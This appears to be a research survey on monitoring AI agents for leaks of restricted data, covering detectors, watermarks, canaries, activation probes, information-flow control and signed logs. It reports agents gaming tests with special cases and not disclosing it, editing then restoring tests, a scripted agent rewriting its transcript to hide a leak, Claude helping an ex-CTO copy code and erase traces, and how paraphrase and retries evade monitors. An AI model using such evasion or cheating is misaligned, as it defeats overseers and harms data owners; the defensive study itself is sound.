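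Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every text before scoring it, so that an attacker could not control the final wording. This lowered the AUC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.95 to 0.81 in a small test, because the new wording reflected the paraphraser more than the original writer. Which model wrote the text affected detection more than most alterations did. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly but did worse than chance on some output from MPT, an older open model. Both collections are in English and date from 2024, so the figures may differ for text by current models.

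### Marking texts that already exist

In the *Text Watermarking* task at the 2026 competition of PAN, a text forensics workshop, teams submitted software that inserts a watermark into finished political speeches. The organisers then altered the marked speeches in ways the teams didn't know in advance, and the software had to recognise them as watermarked. Bevendorff and colleagues note that such a watermark can authenticate any text, whoever wrote it. A company could therefore mark its restricted documents this way.

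The task measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of marked texts identified as marked and the share of unmarked texts identified as unmarked. The overall score also rewarded staying close to the original text.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Similarity in wording (BLEU) | Similarity in meaning (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team yeyang (winner) | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.992 |
| Team alex-csed-3n | 0.819 | 0.071 | 0.887 |
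| Green-list baseline | 0.720 | 0.014 | 0.880 |

The winning system kept nearly all of the original wording and still beat the green-list baseline, which replaced almost all of it. But a balanced accuracy of 0.824 is not enough to judge a monitor by, because it could mean recognising 66% of marked texts with a 1% false-alarm rate, or 82% with an 18% false-alarm rate.

Newer watermarks may survive paraphrasing better. *SAMark* (2026) presents one designed to withstand the paraphrasing of whole paragraphs, and in its own tests it beat ten others under most attacks. But *EntroBench* (2026) reports that ordinary use of a text, without any intent to evade detection, can weaken watermarks substantially. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared watermarks with detectors that need no key and found that no method was best in every setting. Watermarks did better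 than the other detectors when someone had changed individual words, but worse on short texts.

### Testing a monitor of agents

A monitor that looks for copies can fail in the same ways as these detectors, so a company needs to avoid the mistakes researchers made in testing them, even though it has little use for most of the detectors on its own agents' output.

The company should set the monitor's threshold using innocent documents, keep it fixed, and count how many disguised copies the monitor catches. If it compared only AUCs, it might adopt a change that makes the monitor catch fewer copies, as paraphrasing did with Binoculars.

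The innocent documents should also be rewritten in the same way as the copies. Agents spend much of their time summarising and rephrasing material they are allowed to use, so a threshold based on untouched documents could produce far more false alarms than expected. If rewriting raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 20%, as it did for Fast-DetectGPT, the 99 false alarms in the earlier example would become 1,980. To measure the effect, the company could have an agent rewrite a thousand permitted documents and count how many the monitor flags.

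Adding a second detector may help less than expected. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing guided by one detector also lowers detection by others, including watermark detectors. If two detectors each miss 20% of copies, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when both miss the same copies. A second check is more likely to catch what the first missed if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a record of which files the agent opened.

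## Checking outgoing messages and the model's internal activity

Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects emails, uploads and other traffic leaving an organisation, and blocks, edits or reports anything that breaks a rule. It is meant to stop leaks like the one in 2023, when Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Most rules concern either the destination, such as a personal email account, or a recognisable pattern, such as a credit card number. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, point out that people easily get around such rules with a personal device or an encrypted connection.

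Agents are easier to supervise in this respect because a company can make them send everything through a few tools, and a monitor can read each message before it goes out. But a rule that matches the wording of the Leeds memo would still let the rewritten version through.

### Three checks on one patient record

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) tested a monitor that combines three checks, which they call tiers. They gave agents 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with a private record, typically of 29 fields, of which the agent needed about three. Passing on any other field counted as a leak, even if it went only to another agent in the same system.

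Suppose an agent has to book an appointment and holds this record:

| Field | Value | Needed for the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ana Ruiz | Yes |
| Preferred time | Mornings | Yes |
| Social security number | 987-65-4320 | No |
| Diagnosis | E11.9 (the medical code for type 2 diabetes) | No |
| Planted marker | CANARY-4471-ZX | No |

The first tier searches for planted canaries like the marker in the last row. It raises no false alarms, because the marker occurs nowhere else. The second tier searches for structured data, such as social security numbers, card numbers and medical codes. It can mistake a support ticket number like TIC-987-65-4321 for a social security number. In the third tier, a language model scores how closely a message matches a private field in meaning, and a score above 0.72 counts as a leak.

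| Message to the clinic's booking service | Canaries | Patterns | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole record, pasted | Caught | | |
| Ana Ruiz, 987-65-4320, E11.9, prefers mornings | Missed | Caught | |
| Ana Ruiz is under treatment for diabetes and prefers mornings | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the score is above 0.72 |

The last message might score 0.85. If the agent instead wrote that Ana has to eat at regular times, the score might be 0.60 and the message would go out, even though a nurse could guess the diagnosis.

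On 1,000 test passages, El Yagoubi and colleagues measured the following rates:

| Checks | Leaks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Canaries and patterns | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Judge alone | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

All three checks together raised fewer false alarms than the judge alone, so the full system can't simply flag whatever any one check flags.

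The judge matters so much because agents reworded most of what they leaked. In 184 of the 226 leaks that the researchers sorted by type, the agent reworded the information, for example by saying that an account held more than $50,000 instead of giving the exact balance. The researchers think the agents did this to be helpful.

The threshold of 0.72 is a compromise between missed leaks and false alarms. At 0.60, the judge missed only 2.8% of leaks but flagged 12.4% of innocent passages. At 0.85, it missed 21.3% and flagged 1.2%. These rates are rough because they come from 200 passages. In the earlier example of 10,000 outgoing items with 100 real copies, a threshold of 0.72 would catch about 93 copies and raise 475 false alarms, so 16% of the alarms would be real. A threshold of 0.85 would catch 79 copies and raise 119 false alarms, so 40% would be real.

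The rates are per passage, so if the errors were independent, an innocent report of 20 passages would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.72 threshold. The tests were only in English. The judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one should make fewer mistakes. However, the agents ran on models from 2024, and newer models may reword material in ways that are harder to recognise.

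The study also shows that it matters where a monitor looks. When two agents worked together, they leaked something in their final answers in 27.2% of runs and in their messages to each other in 68.8%. A monitor that read only final answers would have missed about three in five of the runs that contained a leak. A prototype that also edited the messages between agents reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In a smaller test, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. The content of tool calls therefore needs checking as much as emails and uploads do.

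### Leaks that keep none of the words

Some companies run software that edits prompts before they go to an outside language model. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this editing hides. One set of 200 prompts identified people or organisations only through context, for example by describing a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. The software redacted the prompts by replacing names and similar details with placeholders. In a further test, a small language model also rephrased the redacted prompts.

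Redaction worked well on wording, leaving only 11% of the identifying phrases intact. The researchers then asked another small model whether each version of 20 of the prompts still identified the same person or organisation. It answered yes for 95% of the unedited prompts, 95% of the redacted ones and 100% of those that the software had redacted and rephrased. People could still be identified by their relationships to each other, which the rephrasing model had kept because the question was about those relationships.

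This is a weak test of how often a stranger could identify someone. The judge read the right answers first, so it may have recognised a person in a description that would fit thousands of executives. The sample also contained no texts that really hid an identity, and a judge that always answered yes would have produced almost the same figures. But the result does show that a count of surviving words can fall by almost 90% while a reader who knows the background still learns everything.

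*SoK* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic privacy" for protecting facts that a text doesn't state but a reader can infer. In one of its examples, a password contains the date 2000-04-01, and a model reveals that the password's owner likes to combine her birth year with a date in spring. That statement contains no part of the password, but anyone who knows her birth year has only about 90 dates left to try. To catch this, a monitor would have to consider what the recipient could infer, which depends on what the recipient already knows.

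Counting words is just as misleading for code. Agyemang and colleagues also edited 300 code samples in which they had marked internal function names, project code names, database structures and passwords. Redaction left 43% of the marked items intact, and redaction with rephrasing left 30%. But this test measured only names and similar details, so `surcharge`, which contains none of the names in `late_fee`, would count as leak-free even though it reveals the bank's whole fee schedule.

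### Marks that survive rewriting

A canary can be harder to find than the marker in Ana Ruiz's record. Raz and colleagues hide an identifier in a document's text, a technique called steganography. Their marks use unusual spaces, invisible characters, look-alike letters or word choice. Word-choice marks work only in decoy documents that a language model writes for the purpose. A detector extracts the identifier and checks it against a register, which makes an accidental match practically impossible. None occurred in 800 checks of unmarked texts.

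They tried each mark on 100 documents. The table shows how often the detector could still read it:

| Alteration | Unusual spaces | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Converting characters to a standard form | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting invisible formatting characters | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
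| Replacing look-alike letters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Deleting everything but basic English characters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Deleting punctuation and capitals | 100% | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing with a language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These canaries would reveal when an agent pastes a confidential file into a message, which is probably a common accident. A monitor that strips out invisible characters before comparing texts has to look for canaries first, or it will delete them. They are useless against paraphrase. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that a rewrite destroys any canary that depends on exact wording, even if the writer doesn't know the canary is there. It proposes canaries carried by meaning, in information that the agent needs for its task.

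*SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) marks text through its meaning, to detect whether a reviewer of a scientific paper let a language model write the review. The method plants an instruction in the PDF of the paper under review, where human readers can't see it. The instruction tells a language model to mention 12 particular true facts from that paper.

The method first generates some ordinary reviews and looks for facts that they rarely mention. It arranges 24 of these facts in 12 pairs, and a code assigned to the document picks one fact from each pair. For example, the code might pick the fact that training took nine days over the fact that the test set contained 1,204 sentences.

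The decoder uses an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. For each pair of facts, it searches the review for both, two sentences at a time. "The system needed nine days of training" would count as a match. A pair is a mismatch if only the other fact appears, and unreadable if the decoder finds neither or can't determine which one the review supports. If at least eight pairs are readable, the score is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches. A review with ten matches, one mismatch and one unreadable pair would score 9.

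A match with the code is evidence of where the text came from, which a similarity score is not. Someone who picked one fact from each pair at random would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching the whole code, and most reviewers wouldn't mention these facts at all. Reviews of unmarked papers had between one and two readable pairs on average, compared with almost 11 for marked papers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the mark on papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024. The columns for reviews caught use a threshold set before any paraphrasing:

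| Treatment of the review | AUC, ICML | Caught, ICML | AUC, ICLR | Caught, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 100% | 0.990 | 98% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.880 | 68% | 0.960 | 92% |
| Paraphrase by a model told that there might be a watermark | 0.990 | 98% | 0.980 | 94% |

The AUC is 0.880, although the method catches 68% of marked reviews, because AUC gives half credit for ties. A marked review with fewer than eight readable pairs gets the same lowest score as nearly all the unmarked reviews.

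Surprisingly, the paraphrase meant to remove the watermark weakened it less than the neutral paraphrase did. The model that wrote the removal paraphrase didn't know what kind of watermark was used, and it may have changed mainly the wording and left the facts alone. An agent that knew the method could leave out incidental facts. The sample may also have been very small, since the published figures would fit 50 reviews of ten papers per conference.

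More fundamentally, the mark works only if the model obeys the hidden instruction. Attackers use the same trick, called indirect prompt injection, when they hide commands in a web page or document that an agent will read. Developers try to train agents to ignore such commands, and an agent that ignored them would leave no mark. All the reviews in the test came from one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and followed a fixed layout with a place for each fact. The three-sentence Leeds memo doesn't contain 24 facts to choose from.

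Meaning-based marks can also protect a collection of documents against use as training data. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes planting claims in 1% of the documents and later questioning a model to see if it has learned them. Detection still had an AUC of 0.864 after complete paraphrasing. But that test combines evidence from many questions, whereas a monitor of outgoing messages may have only one paragraph to check.

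### How a probe works

If a monitor can't rely on the words that come out of a model, it may be able to use the activity that produced them. At each layer of the network, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. To train one, researchers record activations while the model does something they want to detect and while it does other things, and the probe learns a weight for each number. A common form is:

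score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If the weights were 1.5 and −1 and the constant were −1, activations of 2 and 1 would give a score of 0.73, and activations of 0.5 and 1 would give 0.22. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same and takes very little time.

A high score means the model's state resembles the states in the training examples, but it doesn't establish what the model will do next. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) notes that a model may represent a risk internally and still take an unsafe action.

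### Probes for hidden credentials

In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect agents that disguise a password or other credential and send it out because of a command hidden in a document. They used nine kinds of disguise, including a form of paraphrase. Each probe learned from eight kinds and had to detect the ninth. Across eight open models, the average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000. The lowest result was 0.762 on Mistral-7B, for paraphrase, which is the kind closest to disguised copying. The researchers suggest that this model's activity when it picks words to carry a hidden meaning overlaps with its activity in ordinary writing.

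They then built a monitor for an agent and ran it on 126 scenarios, of which 81 were attacks. One probe reads the activations while the model writes. It had an AUC of only 0.677, partly because the agent sometimes used a tool to disguise the material, so the model itself did nothing that the probe could detect. A second probe reads the activations just before the model starts to write and indicates whether it is about to use a tool for this purpose. Together, the two probes had an AUC of 0.918. The model refused 27 of the attacks and went along with the other 54, of which the monitor caught 50.

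Revankar and colleagues compare the AUC of 0.918 with 0.518 for detection from the output alone. This exaggerates the advantage of reading the activations, because the lower figure comes from a different test and from a method that only measures how predictable the text is. In the test with nine disguises, classifiers applied to the finished text had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90, against 0.997 for the probe on the same model. The probe still did better than the best of these classifiers, but only by about 9 points.

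The probe flagged none of 1,489 answers to ordinary or harmful requests, but its false alarm rate on harmless tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining how a code works, depended on the model. It flagged 0% of these with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. Adding 200 harmless examples when setting the threshold brought Mistral's rate down to 5% or less, but Phi-3.5 would need retraining or a more complex classifier. A company would therefore have to retest a probe whenever it changed models.

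The researchers also tried to fool the probe with 120 specially written prompts. None both escaped detection and got a readable credential out. The researchers didn't test a model trained to hide this activity.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) is a second study of credential leaks by two of the same researchers, so the two studies are not fully independent. Its probe compares a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, with their usual values on harmless requests. On Qwen-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Detectors that checked the model's output had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.90, and the best of them compared embeddings.

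The probe also kept working on disguises absent from its training data, including paraphrase, while several text detectors got worse. This is little evidence of whether it can recognise a paraphrase, because the probe takes its reading before the model writes. It detects a prompt that pushes the model towards revealing a credential, so the form of the eventual output hardly matters. Chauhan and Revankar also knew where in the prompt the credentials were, and they warn against expecting such results outside the laboratory.

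### Leaks spread over many turns

An agent can also reveal a secret a little at a time, so that no single message looks suspicious. For this case, Chauhan and Revankar keep a running total. After each reply, a trained model compares it with the real secret and 16 decoys, and gives each of the 17 a share according to how well it fits. If the real secret's share is *p*, the estimated leak in bits is:

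leak = log₂(17 × p)

A reply that fits all 17 equally well leaks nothing. If the real secret's share is one half, the reply leaks about 3.1 bits. The system blocks further replies once the total reaches 10 bits, which in this example happens at the fourth such reply.

In 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight small leaks, the running total detected 90% of the leaking conversations, on average at turn 9, and blocked no harmless ones. A safety classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%, and a search for the secret itself detected none. The running total missed conversations in which the leaks came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the limit. Someone could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the company keeps it across sessions.

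The same idea could help against an agent that paraphrases a confidential report one paragraph at a time. However, the system ignores the content of tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot.

### From credentials to documents and code

Both probe studies concern credentials, which are short and have to arrive intact to be useful. But an agent that rewrites the Leeds memo or `late_fee` can change every detail that doesn't matter to the recipient. Its internal activity may also look the same as when it rephrases documents it is allowed to use, and a probe that detects rewriting would flag the permitted rephrasing too.

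Access to the model is another obstacle. The studies used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. A company that rents a larger model would need the model's developer to run the probe, and the developer would have to know which material each customer restricts and who may receive it.

A fair test of a probe for disguised copying would give an agent two files on the same subject, one restricted and one public, and ask it to rewrite one of them. The agent would have both files open and would paraphrase in every run, so the probe could succeed only by detecting which file the agent was using. Neither study ran a test like this, for prose or code.

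## Following restricted information through an agent's work

A monitor that controls an agent's tools can track what the agent has read and restrict where the agent's later output may go, without having to recognise copied material. This approach, called information-flow control, labels data and blocks actions based on those labels, even if the agent has rewritten the data. It is much older than language models. TaintDroid, for example, used it in 2010 to follow private data through smartphone apps.

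### How FIDES labels a conversation

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that labels everything an agent reads. The simplest labels are "public" and "secret". A more detailed label lists the people who may read the data. If an agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

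For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

A language model can draw on anything in its conversation, and an observer can't easily tell which parts shaped a given sentence. FIDES therefore gives the model's output the combined label of the whole conversation, which is at least as strict as the label of anything in it. Before a tool sends data, ordinary program code compares this label with the list of recipients and allows the call only if every recipient may read the data.

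Suppose a manager asks an agent to write a press notice about a charity run, and the agent opens some other files along the way:

| Step | What happens | Who may read what the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the request and a public web page about the run | Anyone |
| 2 | It opens the Leeds memo, which is for the chief executive, the HR director and the plant manager | Those three |
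| 3 | It opens a redundancy budget, which is for the HR director and the finance director | The HR director |
| 4 | It tries to email a newspaper | FIDES blocks the email |
| 5 | It emails a draft to the HR director | FIDES lets the email through |

The label on the email to the newspaper depends on what the agent has read, so it would be the same whether the agent pasted in the Leeds memo, paraphrased it or translated it into Finnish. A search for similar text would probably miss the message advising a supplier not to sign a contract lasting beyond February, but FIDES would block that too.

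Using labels also avoids flagging independent work as copied. If an agent writes a late-fee function from the bank's brochure and never opens the billing file, its code isn't labeled secret. FIDES would let the code out even if it happened to match `late_fee` line for line.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking prevents secret data from flowing directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. The proof doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from an agent's decisions. For example, an agent that has read the Leeds memo might stop placing the plant's weekly orders. The supplier could guess the reason, and FIDES would have no message to block.

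### Harmless messages that FIDES blocks

Once an agent has opened one secret file, FIDES treats every later message in the conversation as secret. It therefore blocks the press notice even if the notice contains nothing from the memo or the budget.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost of strict labelling on 97 everyday tasks from a benchmark called AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed:

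| Tasks | Plain agent, no rules | Plain agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Most of these losses probably come from a rule about trust, not secrecy. FIDES also labels data that an outsider could have written, such as incoming email, and blocks important actions once the agent has read it. This protects against hidden commands, 152 of which succeeded against the plain agent in the benchmark and none with the rules on. The table therefore shows that strict labels can cause large losses, but it doesn't show how large they would be with a secrecy rule alone.

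FIDES did better than the plain agent on most tasks because it can keep labelled data out of the conversation. Suppose an agent has to file the Leeds memo in an archive and then email a caterer to order lunch. FIDES can store the memo under a name such as `#read_file_0` and show the model only the name. The model calls the archive tool with `#read_file_0`, and the tool receives the real text. The conversation stays labelled public, so the agent may still email the caterer.

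If the model needs information about the memo, it can query a separate model that has no tools and can return only fixed answers, such as yes or no. A company might decide that one such answer reveals too little to matter. But it would have to limit the number of answers, because four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a month of the year.

The tests used FIDES to hide only untrusted data in this way, so they don't show how well hiding works for secrets. GPT-4o often confused the names, and replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Newer models would presumably do better.

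Another way to reduce over-blocking is to find out which inputs influenced an answer and have the model write it again from those inputs alone. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that does this. If the memo and the budget didn't influence the press notice, the model would write the notice again without them, and the new version wouldn't need a secret label. If the method wrongly left out the memo, the new notice might be worse, but the model couldn't copy from the memo because it would no longer have it.

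### FlowSeal: checking messages against the records an agent has read

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that lets an agent that has read secret records still write to outsiders if a checker finds nothing from those records in the message.

A company first registers each sensitive record's text, owner and permitted recipients. Whenever the agent reads something, FlowSeal compares it with the registered records and notes which ones the agent has seen. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions of both.

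FlowSeal also intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks those to blacklisted ones. For other recipients, a separate language model receives the relevant records and the proposed message, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. Like the judge in *AgentLeak*, this model compares meanings. It doesn't receive the agent's conversation, so an outsider who has misled the agent there can't use the same messages to mislead this model.

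The tests used simulated outsiders who tried to get private information from an honest agent. In one attack, the outsider shares a list of true and invented facts about a patient and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves in place are the true ones. The other new attacks ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, or make the request by email and have the agent put the answer in a document. Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with a prompt that told the agent to follow a strict procedure for checking identity and consent:

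| | Prompt only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Private items leaked: shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Private items leaked: deleting wrong entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Private items leaked: email and document | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal kept leaks between 0% and 3.3% across all eight attacks tested, including older ones. Among the other defences, the one that completed the most harmless tasks (75.9%) leaked far more under the new attacks.

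Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker with fixed answers. When the answer was always BLOCKED, which is close to FIDES's strict rule, the agent completed no harmless tasks. In this test, every recipient was unknown and nobody replied to the agent's requests for permission. With the answer always SAFE, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks but leaked 24.9% of the private items in the shared-document attack. The checker therefore accounts for most of FlowSeal's advantage over a blanket rule.

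FlowSeal still held back a lot of information it should have released. In a test where the owner was willing to share the records, agents with FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of them, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences. One reason is that agents with FlowSeal asked for consent less often.

The checker also makes the system depend on wording again. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrase is its main weakness, especially when a sensitive value is part of a longer sentence. They also tested FlowSeal on real Gmail and Notion accounts and found no leaks, but they counted a leak only if a private fact appeared word for word, so the test would have missed a paraphrase.

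All of these tests assume an agent that isn't trying to leak anything. After a block, the agent can reword its message and try again, which helps an honest agent finish its task. A dishonest one could keep rewriting until the checker returned SAFE. If each version had an independent 3% chance of getting through, the agent would have about an even chance of succeeding within 23 attempts. FIDES wouldn't have this weakness, because rewording doesn't change a label. Shim and colleagues didn't run FIDES on their tests, so there is no direct comparison.

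### NeuroTaint: reconstructing the path afterwards

NeuroTaint works from the log of a finished run, so it can't stop a leak, but it can help to explain one. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, designed it mainly to find out whether text from outsiders, such as a malicious web page, had influenced an agent's actions. The same method can trace a restricted file to an outgoing message. It has five steps:

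1. **Build a provenance graph.** Each tool call becomes a point in the graph, and arrows show where its data came from. In one example, an agent saves a note from a confidential forecast of $84.6 million in revenue. Days later, in a new session, it uses the note in a report. NeuroTaint stores a label with the note, so the graph still connects the report to the forecast.
2. **Look for an exact match.** NeuroTaint adds a canary to the source when the agent reads it, and then searches the outgoing message for this marker.
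3. **Look for a partial match.** It finds the longest series of items that occur in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It divides the length of this series by the length of the shorter text, and a result of at least 0.15 usually counts as a match.
4. **Look for a match in meaning.** It compares embeddings, usually with a threshold of 0.60. It also cuts long sources into pieces, so that one relevant paragraph doesn't get lost in a long document.
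5. **Test for influence.** If nothing matches, it replaces the source with a neutral text such as "No relevant information found." A language model then judges whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

The first sentence of the Leeds memo is "The Leeds plant will close on 14 March". If an agent writes "Leeds closes on 14 March", four of its five words appear in the original in the same order, so the partial match, counted in whole words, is 4/5, or 0.8. The rewritten version, "Production at the company's Yorkshire factory ends in mid-March", shares only "the" with the original's eight words. Its score of 1/8, or 0.125, is just below the threshold, but comparing meanings would probably find it.

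The advice to the supplier might not match the memo even in meaning. In the last step, the language model would have to predict whether the agent would have given the same advice without the memo. The agent probably wouldn't have, so NeuroTaint would report the memo's influence. Running the agent several times without the memo would give better evidence than this prediction, but would take more computation.

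Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios spread over 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information was supposed to flow from a source to a sensitive action. F1 again combines precision and recall:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows flagged, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Other scenarios flagged, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
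| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

FIDES scores below the 0.667 that a program would get by flagging all 400 scenarios. But FIDES is built to prevent forbidden flows, not to detect them afterwards. Its 106 false alarms are mostly the same over-blocking as before, in scenarios where the agent read a source and then used a sensitive tool without passing anything on. Many of its misses may have occurred because the test version didn't recognise the tools in four of the frameworks, where FIDES flagged nothing in 80 scenarios.

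The result for NeuroTaint may also be too favourable, because Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. They report using a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for "safe-control policies". If they applied it to the innocent scenarios, NeuroTaint's settings depended on the correct answer. On two benchmarks by other researchers, NeuroTaint and FIDES did almost equally well, although those benchmarks measure unsafe actions instead of information flows.

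NeuroTaint also missed some paraphrased material. In ten of its 13 misses, the agent had paraphrased the material repeatedly or stored it and used it later. Most of its false alarms involved texts on the same topic as the source, or facts the model could have produced without seeing it, so copies are still hard to tell from independent work.

NeuroTaint's false-positive rate was 8%, so in the earlier example of 10,000 items with 100 real copies, only about 11% of its alarms would be real. A second review can filter out false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged scenarios, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but only 8 of the 187 real flows.

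### Records that the agent cannot edit

Prompts and logs can show that an agent had access to the original even when its output doesn't, as in the rewrites that Moumoula and colleagues studied. Files in the agent's workspace can too, because they may include a copy of the original or an early draft that still resembles it.

An agent with a command line can often edit the files in its workspace, and many systems keep the log there. Wang and colleagues therefore treat how a record was made and how well it is protected from changes as separate properties. If the agent can rewrite a detailed log, that log may be less useful than a short, protected one.

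In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) built such a protected record and used it to study cheating on programming tests. Each agent worked in a sealed container, a restricted environment on a larger machine. A program outside the container recorded every tool call and signed the record with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can change or delete an entry and still produce a valid signature. The machine's operating system also counted attempts to use the network.

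In each task, one of the tests was wrong, or the tests contradicted each other, so the only way to pass them all was to cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 attempts, Opus 5.5 in 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 120. The models cheated by adding a special case for the faulty test.

Agents rarely disclosed their cheating on their own. Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats during the task. But when Ghosh asked for a final report that included anything the user should know, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats in the study, including 3 by Haiku. Asking an agent where its code came from is therefore an easy first step for a company. However, these agents apparently weren't trying to hide anything, and an agent that was trying to might lie.

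Adding one sentence to the instructions also reduced cheating. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times without an added sentence, 6 times with "This session is recorded" and once with an explicit ban on special cases. Ghosh then gave Sonnet a second command line, which the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks but never used the second command line to cheat.

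A language model caught all 55 cheats, even when it read only the final reports. Fixed rules applied to the signed record caught 27. The record was more useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed a faulty test, ran it and restored it in the next step. The final files looked untouched, but the record showed both changes. An agent could similarly delete a copy of restricted code from its workspace, leaving no trace in the final files.

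Ghosh also demonstrated how an agent that can edit its own log can hide a leak. A script playing the part of an agent read a password, sent it out and then rewrote its transcript to hide both actions. A simple keyword checker found nothing wrong in the transcript, but the signed record still contained both actions. When Ghosh removed those entries from the signed record as well, the record failed verification.

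No real agent did this in a pilot of 40 runs with Sonnet. None opened the folder with the transcript, so the pilot provides little evidence about what an agent would do if it noticed the opportunity. Signatures protect only against people and programs without the key, so a court or customer would have to trust that the company had kept the key safe and hadn't used it to alter the record.

### Chat logs as evidence against people

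Logs can also show what a person wanted an agent to do. Float Technologies, a four-person company in Copenhagen, says its former chief technology officer used Claude Code to copy all the company's code to private accounts and hide the traces. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Code Helped a Startup's Ex-CTO Copy Its Entire Codebase* that Bloomberg Businessweek reconstructed the case from about 3GB of chat logs.

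According to 凤凰网's *初创科技公司CTO偷走公司全部代码，帮他干活的AI反手破案* (2026), a startup's CTO first asked in January whether Claude could copy everything on his work computer. Claude proposed a backup system that would also copy the company's GitHub repositories to his private account. He wanted the system to leave no traces and be able to erase itself. After his suspension in April, he told Claude to remove all evidence of the backups from the computer.

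One of the founders found the chat logs in hidden files and had another instance of Claude examine them. Float dismissed the officer and sued him, and police searched his home. The code was apparently copied unchanged, but the logs would have been just as useful if Claude had rewritten every line. They survived by luck, though, because they were on a computer the suspect controlled. If Claude had deleted the hidden files, Float might have had much less evidence.

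In another case, the hospitality company Dorsia alleges that a former engineer planned his move to a competitor on a Claude account that Dorsia paid for, and that he ignored Claude's warnings about taking confidential information with him (Law360, *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*). If that is true, the chat is evidence of what he knew, which comparing the two companies' code could not provide.

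### What labels and logs miss

A session record can't show what a model learned in training. Claude could describe chardet's design without opening its source code, and a log of that conversation would record no access to the original. FIDES treats the model as public. If a company had trained a model on its restricted code, the strict rule would require a secret label on everything the model wrote, so the model could no longer send anything to outsiders.

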